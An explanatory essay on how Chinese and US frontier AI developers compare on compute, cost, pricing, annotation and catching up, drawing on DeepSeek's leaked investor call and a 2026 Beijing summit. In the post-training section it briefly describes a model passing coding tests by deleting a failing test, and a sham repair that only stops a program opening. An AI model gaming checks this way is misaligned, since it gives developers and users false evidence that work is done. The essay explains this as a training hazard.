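# Chinese and US frontier AI developers: cost, product quality, training data and whether starting later helps

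## How frontier models are built and paid for, and what a late start could change

Frontier developers are companies whose AI models are among the world's most capable or at most about two years behind them. Nearly all are American or Chinese. The American companies have far more compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train, test and run models. Chinese companies still build models that come close, and some observers credit part of this to starting later, because a latecomer can copy what worked, skip what failed and buy the same machinery for less. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of how developers make a model, what people count as its cost, and economics that is much older than AI.

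The main American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), with Meta and xAI somewhat behind. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, whose parent is the investment firm High-Flyer; Moonshot (Kimi); Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM); MiniMax; and the AI arms of the internet companies Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance (Doubao). Many of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. For a sense of the difference in scale, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 at over ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.)

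### Teaching a model to fix a bug

Suppose a calendar program crashes every 29 February, and a developer wants a model that can repair it.

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, split into words or pieces of words called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens a little more likely. The text includes a lot of program code, as well as manuals and old forum discussions. After pre-training, the model can continue a half-written file quite plausibly, but if it is given a crash report, it may simply write more of the report, since that is a likely continuation.

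Post-training covers the later stages, which make the model useful and reliable. Some of it depends on data annotation, in which people, often experts, write answers, grade outputs or build tasks. For the calendar bug, an experienced programmer might write out an example repair, from reading the report to finding the faulty line and correcting the leap-year rule. The developer then trains the model to imitate many such examples. Another programmer might compare two of the model's repairs, one that fixes the rule and one that merely stops the program from opening on 29 February, and mark the first as better. Further training shifts the model towards the kind of answer graders prefer.

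The model then practices in a reinforcement-learning environment, which is a simulated task with an automatic or written grading rule. Here it would be a sealed-off copy of the calendar program, including the bug, with tools for reading, editing and running the code. The model makes many attempts, software runs a set of tests on each, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common. People have to build the environment and the tests, and the tests are the difficult part, because if a model can pass by deleting a failing test, training will teach it to do that.

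Pre-training costs are mostly for chips, annotation costs are mostly for people's time, and environments need both. A late start could help with each in a different way. A follower can pre-train with a recipe that others have already tested, buy tasks from suppliers that grew up serving the leaders, and use a stronger model's answers in place of the programmer's worked examples, which is called distillation.

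### Four things that people call cost

When people call a model cheap, they may mean the cost of the final training run, which is the compute for the one run that produced the released model. They may instead mean total research spending, which adds salaries, data, failed runs and earlier experiments. Or they may mean the cost of serving users, which is what the developer spends on chips and electricity to answer requests, or the price it charges, which can be above or below that cost.

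Take two invented companies, Aster and Birch, that sell models for repairing software.

| | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $10 million | $50 million |
| Total research spending, including that run | $300 million | $200 million |
| Cost of serving a million tokens | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Price of a million tokens | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Tokens used per attempt at a bug | 1.2 million | 0.3 million |
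| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% | 75% |

Aster's training run cost a fifth as much as Birch's, and Aster charges a fifth as much per token. But it spent 50% more than Birch on research, because it discarded many designs before the cheap run worked, and it loses a dollar on every million tokens it sells. Its customers also pay more for a repaired bug. An attempt costs $1.20 with Aster and $1.50 with Birch, but Aster's customers need two attempts on average, so they pay $2.40 per repair, while Birch's pay $2.00. This cost per task is the price per token times the tokens used, including those used in failed attempts.

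Epoch AI found that most of the compute AI developers pay for goes to experiments, and that the final training run is usually a small part of the total. This is true of MiniMax and Zhipu as well as the richer American companies.

Discussions of AI costs often mix up training costs, research spending, total company spending and prices. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, a book excerpt (Ngai and Leung, 2026), reports the claim that DeepSeek trained its early-2025 model for only $6 million, and calls this "pocket change compared to OpenAI or Google expenditures". That compares the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies. DeepSeek had said in its own technical report that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. The excerpt then discusses engineers' pay, which is part of research spending, and a DeepSeek price that was a twentieth of ChatGPT's. A low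 price can come from an efficient model, a thin margin or a willingness to lose money, and the price alone isn't enough to determine which.

### What economists have said about coming late

The idea that latecomers have an advantage is usually traced to Alexander Gerschenkron, a Harvard economic historian who studied how European countries industrialised. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) called Marx's view that backward countries would follow the path of advanced ones a half-truth. He agreed that Germany had broadly followed England's path, but argued that a backward country may develop quite differently "by the very virtue of its backwardness", including in how fast it grows.

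Gerschenkron's explanation is mostly about substitutes, though people tend to remember the part about borrowed technology. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, a review essay on the book, describes its central idea as backward countries finding replacements for supposed prerequisites. England had industrialised through the market. Germany was short of capital and formed large banks to supply it, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state stepped in directly. The further behind a country started, the more heavily it intervened, the bigger its plants were and the more it relied on advanced foreign methods. When such a country took off, it grew in a sudden spurt.

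AI offers a fairly close parallel. Developers short of compute have a strong reason to look for methods that need less of it, including risky ones, and Epoch AI cites two of DeepSeek's inventions as examples. MLA cuts the memory a model needs while it answers, and GRPO simplifies reinforcement learning. In Gerschenkron's terms, these are substitutes for missing chips. But they owe more to scarcity than to starting late, since a pioneer with few chips would have had the same reason to look for them.

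Fishlow also criticizes the theory for dwelling on the countries that caught up, when many didn't. The same criticism applies to reasoning from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are followers that did well. 01.AI, founded by the former head of Google China, also had the benefit of a late start. Ngai and Leung recount that it began in 2023 as a pure developer of language models and soon turned to selling AI agents to businesses.

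In a modern version of the theory, by Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) in *Technology and Economic Development*, countries behind the frontier improve faster by adopting technology that already exists there, while those at the frontier have to invent. The advantage shrinks as the gap closes, since there is less left to adopt. In the long run the follower grows at the same rate as the leader but stays some distance behind. The size of the remaining gap depends on the follower's own characteristics, such as education, institutions and "absorptive capacity", the ability to put other people's knowledge to use.

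A toy version (much simpler than theirs) shows why. Say the leader improves by *g* points a year on some scale of capability. The follower improves by *i* points through its own inventions, and also picks up a fraction *s* of the gap each year by borrowing. The gap stops changing when the two improve equally fast, which happens at

gap = (*g* − *i*) / *s*.

With *g* = 12, *i* = 8 and *s* = 0.5, the gap settles at 8 points. If the follower becomes twice as good at borrowing, so that *s* = 1, the gap halves to 4. Borrowing alone can't close the gap, because the follower would have nothing left to borrow once it caught up. The gap closes only if *i* equals *g*, which means the follower has to invent as fast as the leader does.

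In practice, a leader can keep its best model to itself for a while, which lowers *s*. Some borrowed methods also suit the borrower badly, which Acemoglu and colleagues call inappropriate technology. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, is an example in AI. According to Epoch AI, it saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so companies with the most compute benefit most.

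### Companies that come first

Gerschenkron studied whole countries over decades. For companies, *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) is the standard survey, and it identifies three main ways for a pioneer to gain. The pioneer can hold a technological lead, through experience or by winning a patent or research race. It can take scarce assets before rivals get to them. It can also benefit from customers who would have to pay to switch. Later entrants gain in four ways: they free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until uncertainty about technology and demand has cleared up, enter when a new technology creates an opening, and profit from the pioneer's slowness to change.

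There are clear examples of free-riding in AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several developers had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI cites both cases as evidence that copying happens, but doubts that it is enough. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival continued to improve its own models. Knowing which approaches have failed should save a follower money on experiments, but MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't eliminated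 most of that work.

Starting later can also save money without any copying. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, also reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability over time. Building last year's best model therefore costs less this year for any company, including the one that built it first.

In an encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage*, Lieberman (2010) wrote that a technological lead is hard to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to leapfrog the pioneer. He also wrote that taking scarce resources early seldom gives a large advantage in practice. That point needs care with advanced chips, because Chinese developers are short of them largely due to US export controls, and starting earlier wouldn't have exempted anyone from those. In *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, Lieberman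 and Montgomery (1998) pointed out that a pioneer can hire the best skilled staff first, but they can leave. They considered experience a stronger advantage, citing surveys in which learning and lead time usually protected companies better than patents did.

Companies that sell a product first often fail. Lieberman and Montgomery report a study by Golder and Tellis of 36 product categories, in which 47% of these pioneers failed, compared with 8% of early market leaders, which often weren't the pioneers. They also report a review of 90 published tests for first-mover advantage, which found that the results depended heavily on four choices of method, such as measuring success by market share or leaving out a company's abilities. A study that made none of these choices had an 8% chance of finding that pioneers did better, and one that made all four had a 99% chance. Decades of further research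 haven't settled whether moving first helps. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Lieberman says that "being first is better in some circumstances".

### Three questions for any claimed advantage

To separate what a follower saved by starting later from what it saved through skill, it is useful to compare its cost with what the leader would pay to build the same model today. The leader originally built its model with more expensive chips and cruder methods. If its cost would have fallen just as far, the follower's saving came from starting later, and only any saving beyond that can be due to skill. The two are easy to confuse, partly because companies don't enter at random. Lieberman and Montgomery noted that weaker innovators may enter late because they have no choice, while others wait on purpose and arrive with strengths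 the pioneer lacked.

Could the leader have it too? Epoch AI makes this the condition that decides whether efficiency helps a company with little compute to compete: if both sides gain equally from a trick, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. DeepSeek published MLA and GRPO, so any American company can use them. Distilling a stronger rival's model is different, because whoever has the strongest model has no stronger rival to learn from. (It can still distil its own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.)

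A follower's savings from copying run out as it catches up, but it keeps any structural advantage, meaning one that comes from lasting conditions. For Chinese developers, low pay and subsidised electricity may be such advantages. Ngai and Leung put the average Chinese AI engineer's pay at about $57,000 a year. Epoch AI, looking only at junior researchers, gives $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek and roughly $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither low pay nor subsidised electricity comes from starting late, so a Chinese developer that caught up would still have both, at least until rivals began bidding for its staff.

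## DeepSeek's investor meeting of May 2026: cost, chips, annotation and time

In mid-May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spent nearly four hours on a video call with investors. He seldom speaks in public, but on the call he explained in unusual detail what DeepSeek's models cost to run, how far he thought the company was behind the American developers, and why. In late July a text of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet. It is probably the fullest account of how the head of a leading Chinese developer sees his company's position, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine.

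### How far to trust the text

The text appears to come from a machine transcription of a recording. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, says the recording is 3 hours and 44 minutes long. Several edited versions followed. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, published 13 questions and answers in English and warned readers that Liang hadn't confirmed the recording. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, translated 118 extracts that the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech had sorted by topic, and added comments written as if in 2030.

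There is decent evidence that the meeting happened and that the leaked text is mostly right. Five weeks before the leak, Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Financing Story*, described the call and some of the lines that investors were repeating. In one, Liang said that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work, came to make up 20% of GDP, a company that wanted 5% would lose to one that wanted 1%, which would lose to one that wanted 0.1%. The leaked text has nearly the same passage. A forger could have copied it from Liu, but another match is harder to fake. Liu describes an investor who talked for ten minutes and asked three long questions, the last of which Liang forgot and had to hear again. In the transcript, an investor makes a long speech and announces two questions but asks three. After giving two answers, Liang asks what the remaining question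 was.

DeepSeek's reaction also suggests the text is real. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company suspended a second funding round within days of the comments going viral. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly furious about the leak.

Single words and numbers are less reliable. In Wu's version, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession DeepSeek makes, although DeepSeek releases its models openly and he defends this at length. Wu suspected a transcription error, and the longer Chinese text has no "not". In The Low Down's version, Liang calls the "office" level a fairly certain target for a coding agent and the "MIS" level only a goal. A note explains MIS as DeepSeek's own training software. Liang much more likely said Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's Claude models, and meant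 which American model he expected to match. An English text from the news site 36Kr overstates several sums of money tenfold, including 500 billion yuan for a funding round of about 50 billion.

### Compute, and how far behind

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek lacked only the Americans' resources, by which he mostly meant chips. He put its stock at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous month or two. He saw almost no gap in talent, since some of the same group of people had gone abroad and others had stayed, more or less at random. Where Chinese researchers were weaker, he blamed compute, because people learn by running experiments and DeepSeek could run fewer. He thought compute could explain every difference, even those in applications.

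His main example was model size. Many current models use, or "activate", only some of their parameters for each token. Liang thought the largest American models activated about 800 billion parameters and the largest Chinese ones only tens of billions. The American companies don't publish this figure, so the 800 billion is his estimate. He said training a model that big would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those for research. DeepSeek therefore planned to keep experimenting with models that activate tens of billions of parameters, where it still had a lot to learn, and then move up to about 150 billion. He hoped to start training at that size by the end of 2026.

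I̶n̶ one answer Liang gave several different figures for the lag.

He first put the lag at 12 months, then at 12 to 18 months, then at 6 to 12. He then summarized DeepSeek's position as two years behind with a twentieth of the American compute, but a moment later said "one to two years". He called this a narrative and said he wanted to change it to a lag of three to six months with a larger fraction of the compute. Elsewhere in the meeting, he said Chinese models might be good enough to replace foreign ones before the end of the year.

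None of these is a measurement, and they probably don't all refer to the same thing. Liang expected DeepSeek to end up close to a rival model at around 50 billion activated parameters, but well behind that rival's larger, unreleased model. The transcript garbles the rival model's name, though Opus would fit here too. A developer can be six months behind on the models most people use and two years behind on the largest. Working out how much of the one-twentieth comes from doing the work later takes a separate calculation.

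Liang came closest to claiming a latecomer advantage when an investor asked about obsolete chips. He said DeepSeek had to accept smaller models and some delay, but being behind also gave it more time and some existing technology to work from, which left room for clever methods. The answer breaks off there. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a 暗涌Waves interview about the investment firm's move into AI, he had said that copying a model was cheap because a company could start from public papers and code and needed only a few training runs. Research cost more because it required many experiments and comparisons. The saving he described therefore comes from copying, but he founded DeepSeek to do research.

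He was also much gloomier about efficiency in 2024. He told the journalist Lily Yu that the best Chinese developers needed about twice the compute of the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and that getting less out of their data doubled this again, to four times the compute for the same result. The change from four times to a twentieth in two years probably overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure seems to compare developers at the same moment, while the later one is for DeepSeek finishing a year or two after the Americans.

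### Prices that repay the servers in ten months

DeepSeek's low prices have led many people to assume that it sells at or below cost. Liang described something quite different. DeepSeek sets its prices, he said, so that a batch of servers bought at market prices pays for itself in about ten months. The servers last much longer than that, so

lifetime revenue ÷ cost of the servers = lifetime in months ÷ 10.

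Liang expected Nvidia chips to last five years, which would bring in revenue of six times the cost. He called this "six times profit", although the figure doesn't subtract the cost. For Huawei's chips he assumed three years at most, which lowers the multiple to 3.6. Both figures depend on the servers staying busy and the price not falling, and neither accounts for electricity.

The rule is consistent with an analysis that DeepSeek published in February 2025, described by ChinaTalk, which put a day's revenue at $562,027 and profit at 545% of cost, making revenue about six and a half times cost. DeepSeek presented the revenue as what it would have earned by charging the full price of R1, its reasoning model, for every token, though much of the use was free. ChinaTalk treats it as money that DeepSeek earned, but actual sales were far lower. The Information's *Deepseek* page reports revenue of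 about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) for the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the total for 2025. That puts 2025 revenue at around $7 million, which DeepSeek would have earned in less than two weeks at $562,027 a day.

DeepSeek may well make a large profit on each token it sells while losing money overall. Liang said about $1 billion a year in revenue from selling access to its models would cover research and all its other costs. DeepSeek was a long way from that figure, even if sales kept growing quickly after July.

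He also explained why he didn't charge more, even though demand hardly responded to price at this level and doubling the price would, he said, nearly double revenue. DeepSeek had once launched a model at a high price for fear of too much demand, and when it later cut the price to a quarter, employees cheered in the company chat. Liang also had a commercial reason: other companies can sell access to DeepSeek's open-weight models, but he believed they couldn't make money at DeepSeek's price because their costs were several times higher. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, a host with twenty times the costs could undercut it.

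This is plausible, but Liang offered no figures for the other hosts' costs. He also said DeepSeek had given up nothing by being open. Wu objects that nobody can know this, because nobody can see how a closed DeepSeek would have done.

### Is the advantage in cost and product structural?

When an investor asked where Chinese models might beat American ones, Liang said there might be no general structural advantage, but there was one in cost and product. He explained the cost advantage by saying of the Americans, in The Low Down's translation, that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". The Americans can solve a problem by adding chips, whereas DeepSeek has to get more out of each chip. A more efficient design also lets DeepSeek train a larger model on the chips it has.

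I think this explains well why DeepSeek is efficient, but it gives little reason to think the advantage is structural. If American companies don't work on cost because they don't need to, they could start once they need to, and DeepSeek's published methods would help them.

 

Elsewhere in the meeting, Liang gave a more durable reason. He expected China eventually to produce the most chips and the most electricity, and so to sell AI more cheaply, as it does many manufactured goods. China does not yet produce the most chips, however. He thought limited chip production would hold Chinese developers back through 2028, but probably not five years after the meeting.

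The claim about product is weaker. The Low Down gives the explanation as "Product is similar", but the garbled Chinese sentence mentions "many companies", so Liang was probably praising Chinese companies' product skills in general. DeepSeek itself puts little effort into product, and Liang said it left many of its products unfinished on purpose. He classed hallucination, where a model confidently states something false, as a product problem that better post-training could reduce. He said it wasn't a priority, though it is a large part of quality for anyone who has to check a model's answers.

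Liang's lack of interest in users is deliberate. When DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular in early 2025, he didn't spend money to keep the new users. The company at one point considered dropping its consumer products, but kept them because users stayed. Liang reasoned that products have short lives while models are improving this fast. He said a commercial plan from six months earlier would have been about advertising and online shopping, and would now be useless. He preferred to work on AGI and sell whatever came out along the way.

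He ranked cost first among the factors that would ultimately separate AI companies, followed by time and then user experience. He gave little weight to being first with a product, and thought Anthropic would soon lose its first-mover advantage in coding agents.

### Half the core researchers on data

Liang's claim that everything comes down to compute fits annotation least well. When asked about post-training, he said the gap was mainly in high-quality annotated data.

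He said that at its level of investment, DeepSeek couldn't afford as much of this work as the American companies. He called it painfully expensive whether DeepSeek hired outsiders or did it in-house, so the company began with the cheaper kinds of data. He said half the company was labelling data, including "half of our core researchers, our most important people", and that at this stage solving AI came down to labelling.

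The "half" is probably a rough figure, since Liang also said in the same meeting that about half of his colleagues preferred OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, and that assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time. But even a third would be remarkable. Using researchers this way moves the annotation expense to the research payroll, where it is harder to see, and the research they don't do in the meantime is a larger loss than the money.

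Liang's statement that annotation costs the same in China as in the US, especially at the high end, is more surprising. Chinese engineers earn much less than American ones, so a worked example of a bug repair ought to be cheaper in Hangzhou than in San Francisco. Liang didn't explain why it isn't. Part of the reason may be that American vendors are prominent in the outside market for expert data. If he is right, lower pay gives Chinese developers no advantage in annotation, one of the inputs they most need.

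Later an investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training after the funding round. Liang said it would, but that the bottleneck in annotation was time. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, with more capital and chips, while Chinese developers had been working seriously on annotation for only about half a year. The Chinese developers were already expanding as fast as they could, and more money wouldn't speed them up. He expected China to be handling the problem fairly well within a year.

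The two answers, that DeepSeek can't afford the data and that money makes little difference, could both be true if an earlier shortage of money delayed its annotation work and left it short of time now. A developer with a small budget puts off expensive annotation. When it does begin, it has to find experts, write instructions for them, check their work and learn which tasks improve the model, and each of these takes months however much it spends. Researchers may be doing the labelling partly because few others at the company can yet judge what good data looks like.

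His one-year forecast is hard to test because "fairly well" could mean either that Chinese data will be good enough to stop holding the models back, or that it will be as good as American data, which US developers will also spend the year improving.

Liang hopes that continual learning will eventually make models much less dependent on annotation. Models capable of it would pick up knowledge on the job, as a new employee does over the first two months, without another heavy round of training. He said that an employee told to fetch Wang knows who Wang is, while today's models need someone to supply all of that background.

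If models could learn from their own work, the new technology could also help latecomers in particular, because the expert data that American companies have collected would lose some of its value. But Liang said that nobody, including DeepSeek, had found a method that worked. American companies are also looking for one, and they have more chips to use in the search.

### Why DeepSeek raised money

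DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, funded it for its first three years. In the 2023 interview, Liang said he had been talking to possible funders, but that venture capitalists wanted quick products and a way to cash out, which made it hard to raise money for research. In 2024 he told Yu that he had no plans to raise funds in the short term, and that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

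The funding round that closed in June 2026 raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) gives a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the investment. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a national AI investment fund about 1 billion. Outside investors supplied around 30 billion, and Liang kept full voting control, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). On those figures, the outside investors received roughly 7% of the company.

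TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the round's main purposes as compute, hiring and model development. Liang gave the investors another purpose, keeping staff. He said the greatest risk to DeepSeek was that its people would leave, and that the round had greatly reduced this risk because employees now held valuable share options. Liu reports that Liang's most important condition for investors was that they not poach DeepSeek's staff or encourage them to start their own companies.

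### Is money a problem?

Liang's most confident statement about money came while he was talking about his staff. If the team stayed together, he said, DeepSeek would certainly reach AGI. Money was not a problem, and shortages of other things would at most make it late, by perhaps half a year or a year. (The Chinese text is garbled here: the "year" is clear, but "half a year" is a guess at a word that makes no sense as written.)

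Liang's remarks about buying chips support his view, at least in the short term. He would gladly have spent all 50 billion yuan on chips within six months, even at a premium, because money in the bank earned about 2% and servers paid for themselves in ten months. But he couldn't find enough chips at a reasonable price. He said DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done superbly if the company managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. That would leave most of the new money unspent at the end of the year. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips, too few to change this. ChinaTalk reports Liang as saying that DeepSeek could also get some "noncompliant chips".

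But servers earn money only when customers use them, and Liang said that demand would limit sales to businesses, so the ten-month rule doesn't show that 20 billion yuan of chips would earn back their cost. Under his rule, servers costing about 680 million yuan would be enough to earn 475 million yuan in seven months. Twenty billion yuan would buy nearly 30 times as many. Unless sales grew enormously, most of the new chips would go to research and training, and DeepSeek would have to pay for those out of its capital.

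Money matters more when the aim is to match American developers. Liang said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the largest American ones even if it spent all 50 billion yuan, and couldn't afford to run such a model even if it trained one. He said compute was short because China couldn't buy enough chips and its companies invested much less than American ones. DeepSeek was also seeking a second round of funding only weeks after closing the first, which suggests that it didn't already have all the money it could use. But it suspended that round over a leak, so it can't have needed the cash urgently.

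These statements are easier to reconcile if "not a problem" means that DeepSeek won't run out of money before it reaches its goal. Liang didn't promise to get there before other companies, or at the same time. In 2026, more money would have bought DeepSeek few extra chips and sped up annotation only a little. Over several years, however, richer companies can get ahead by placing larger orders and starting expensive work sooner.

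Liang's estimate of the delay looks too low, though. If compute explains all the differences between DeepSeek and the Americans, the shortage accounts for the whole lag, which by his figures may be as long as two years. The same delay also leaves a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up, which Liang expects because AI can help with AI research. For example, if the leader improves by 12 points a year on some scale of capability, a follower one year behind is 12 points short, and that gap eventually grows to 24 points if the leader speeds up to 24 points a year and the follower stays one year behind.

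## What other Chinese labs say about the gap: the January 2026 summit and later insider accounts

Liang spoke privately to people investing in DeepSeek. Four months earlier, on 10 January 2026, senior researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent had discussed the gap publicly at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted the summit, and DeepSeek did not attend. Two English texts cover the panel discussion and mostly agree: ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), which cuts a 40-page Chinese transcript by half, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

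Accounts of the summit differ on its best-known remark. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that China's open-weight releases might lead people to think it had overtaken the US. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said "our gap might still be widening" because American models were mostly closed. Geopolitechs quotes him as saying only that the gap may not have narrowed. In eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he explains more fully that American companies have many models they haven't released.

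Tang was inferring this, since he can't see unreleased American models either. His inference is a good reason to think the gap is larger than public comparisons suggest. But for the gap to be widening, American companies would have to be holding back more than they used to, and Tang gave no evidence of that.

He had a reason to sound more cheerful. Zhipu had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange two days before, raising about $558 million, according to White (2026) in *Eight Days in China*. The founder of a newly listed company would normally prefer to say it is catching up. On the other hand, the panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, ended by appealing for more capital and compute for Chinese AI, and a worrying gap strengthens that appeal.

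Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, gave a technical talk and didn't offer any odds. He mainly discussed how to get more out of each token of training data. He said that Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, had doubled this efficiency. White notes that Muon builds on work by the researcher Keller Jordan and that DeepSeek later adopted Moonshot's version. Because other labs can adopt Muon this easily, it doesn't give any of them a lasting edge.

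### What the compute goes on

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the US had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. Liang's figure of a twentieth falls within that range. Lin also said that meeting delivery commitments used up the vast majority of his side's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. He knew directly how his own side used its compute, but could only guess at the American side.

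If both claims are right, the two differences multiply. Suppose an American company has 30 times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese company can use only a fifth of its own that way. The American company then has 75 times as much compute for research.

Researchers at other Chinese companies have described the split differently. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading companies in late April and early May, reported in his newsletter Interconnected (2026) that some divided their chips 3:1:1 among research, pre-training and post-training. Others told him they used about half for research. If both sides used half for research, the ratio in the example would fall back to 30.

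Lin may have been counting something different from Xu's hosts. A 3:1:1 split leaves no chips for serving users, so it probably covers only the chips set aside for building models. Lin also worked for a company with a large cloud business, which needs chips to serve its customers. Both accounts are testimony about internal figures, and Xu doesn't say which companies gave them.

Like Liang, Lin thought scarcity could make engineers more efficient, and he wondered if it might lead to models and chips being designed together. But he said he had missed such a chance in 2021. A new chip takes about three years to bring out, so Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers by then. He wouldn't commit to an answer and said he didn't even know if he would still be at Alibaba. Models did remain Transformers, he was still at Alibaba, and he regretted not pushing the team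 harder. Waiting three years would have answered the team's question, but it would also have delayed the chip by three years.

### The odds of a Chinese leader

Li asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called that very optimistic. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher making his first public appearance for Tencent, said the probability was "quite high". Tang and the fourth panellist, the computer scientist Yang Qiang, gave no numbers. eWeek reported that the speakers put the chance below 20%, but Lin's 20% was the only figure given.

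Yao argued that Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it, as they have in electric cars and other manufacturing. He said that pre-training was very hard, but that once someone had proved it possible, Chinese teams could work it out within months. He also attributed part of the gap to timing, since OpenAI had started this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023.

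This argument explains how China could catch up, but to lead, Yao thought, it would need better chipmaking equipment, business customers willing to pay, and more people prepared to take big risks on unproven ideas. He said Chinese researchers still preferred safer problems to ones like continual learning, where nobody knew if a solution existed. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next paradigm shift, Yao named OpenAI. That answer is hard to reconcile with "quite high", unless he expected the next paradigm to be easy to copy too. He also had good reason to sound hopeful, since he was new in a senior job at Tencent and building a research team.

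Tang and Lin thought younger researchers were becoming bolder. Tang's examples were Lin, Yao and the Kimi team, two of whom were on the panel with him. These are all personal accounts of culture, and nobody offered a way to measure it.

Yao also explained why being slightly behind can be expensive for a lab that sells to businesses. An employee might earn $200,000 a year and have ten tasks a day. The best model, at $200 a month, can do eight or nine of them, and a weaker one, at $20 or $50, can do five or six. If the tasks are equally valuable, the three extra tasks are worth about $60,000 a year, while the better model costs about $2,000 a year more. The employee also has to check the weaker model's work more, without knowing in advance which tasks it will fail. The example is only illustrative, but it shows why a price several times lower may not be enough to win these customers.

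### A year inside ByteDance

Zhang Chi is more pessimistic than anyone on the panel. He joined Seed, ByteDance's AI division, in early 2025 and left about a year later for Peking University. In April 2026 he said on the Into Asia podcast (*A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*) that Chinese models were still far behind and that the gap was growing.

Zhang first blamed slow iteration. He said Google was rumoured to complete a full round of pre-training and post-training in three months, while ByteDance probably needed six. That would give Google four chances a year to learn from its mistakes and ByteDance two. He linked the difference to chips and to software infrastructure, which he knew at both companies because he had once interned at Google.

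He also described managers who cared mainly about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Each team leader was responsible for particular benchmarks, and a poor result could hurt a researcher's evaluation. By December 2024, Seed believed it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by its own standard. When DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared, the team realised its own model wasn't good enough. Zhang said that large Chinese companies' models look competitive on paper but do worse in real use.

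His third complaint was that many people in Chinese companies avoided the slow work of building a data pipeline (the staff and systems that produce good training examples) because distilling Claude, Gemini or GPT was quicker. He thought China might have the world's best distillation technique, but doubted that this was much of an advantage.

The first section's toy model of catching up shows how such a shortcut can backfire. The gap, (*g* − *i*) / *s*, was 8 points when the leader improved by *g* = 12 a year, the follower's own inventions added *i* = 8 and the follower's borrowing rate was *s* = 0.5. If the follower neglected its own data and got better at distillation, so that *i* fell to 4 and *s* rose to 1, the gap would still be 8 points and the work would be cheaper. But if the leader then cut off access and *s* fell back to 0.5, the gap would grow to 16 points.

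Zhang thought the gap was growing mainly because of user feedback. People use American models for important work, the developers learn from that use, and the better models attract more of it. His interviewer, Chang Che, called this a first-mover advantage. Zhang said few people trust Chinese models with anything important, and Yao had said at the summit that most people in China use AI as a better search engine. So even ByteDance may get little of this feedback, though its Doubao is China's most-used chatbot, with 226 million monthly users at the end of 2025 by White's account.

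Yao said a company with tens of thousands of employees could get round this by collecting data from their real work instead of depending on hired annotators. For coding, though, the engineers would need to use their employer's model. When the American researcher Nathan Lambert toured Chinese AI companies that spring, every researcher who discussed coding tools with him mentioned building with Claude, although Anthropic doesn't offer it in China. A few also used their own company's tools.

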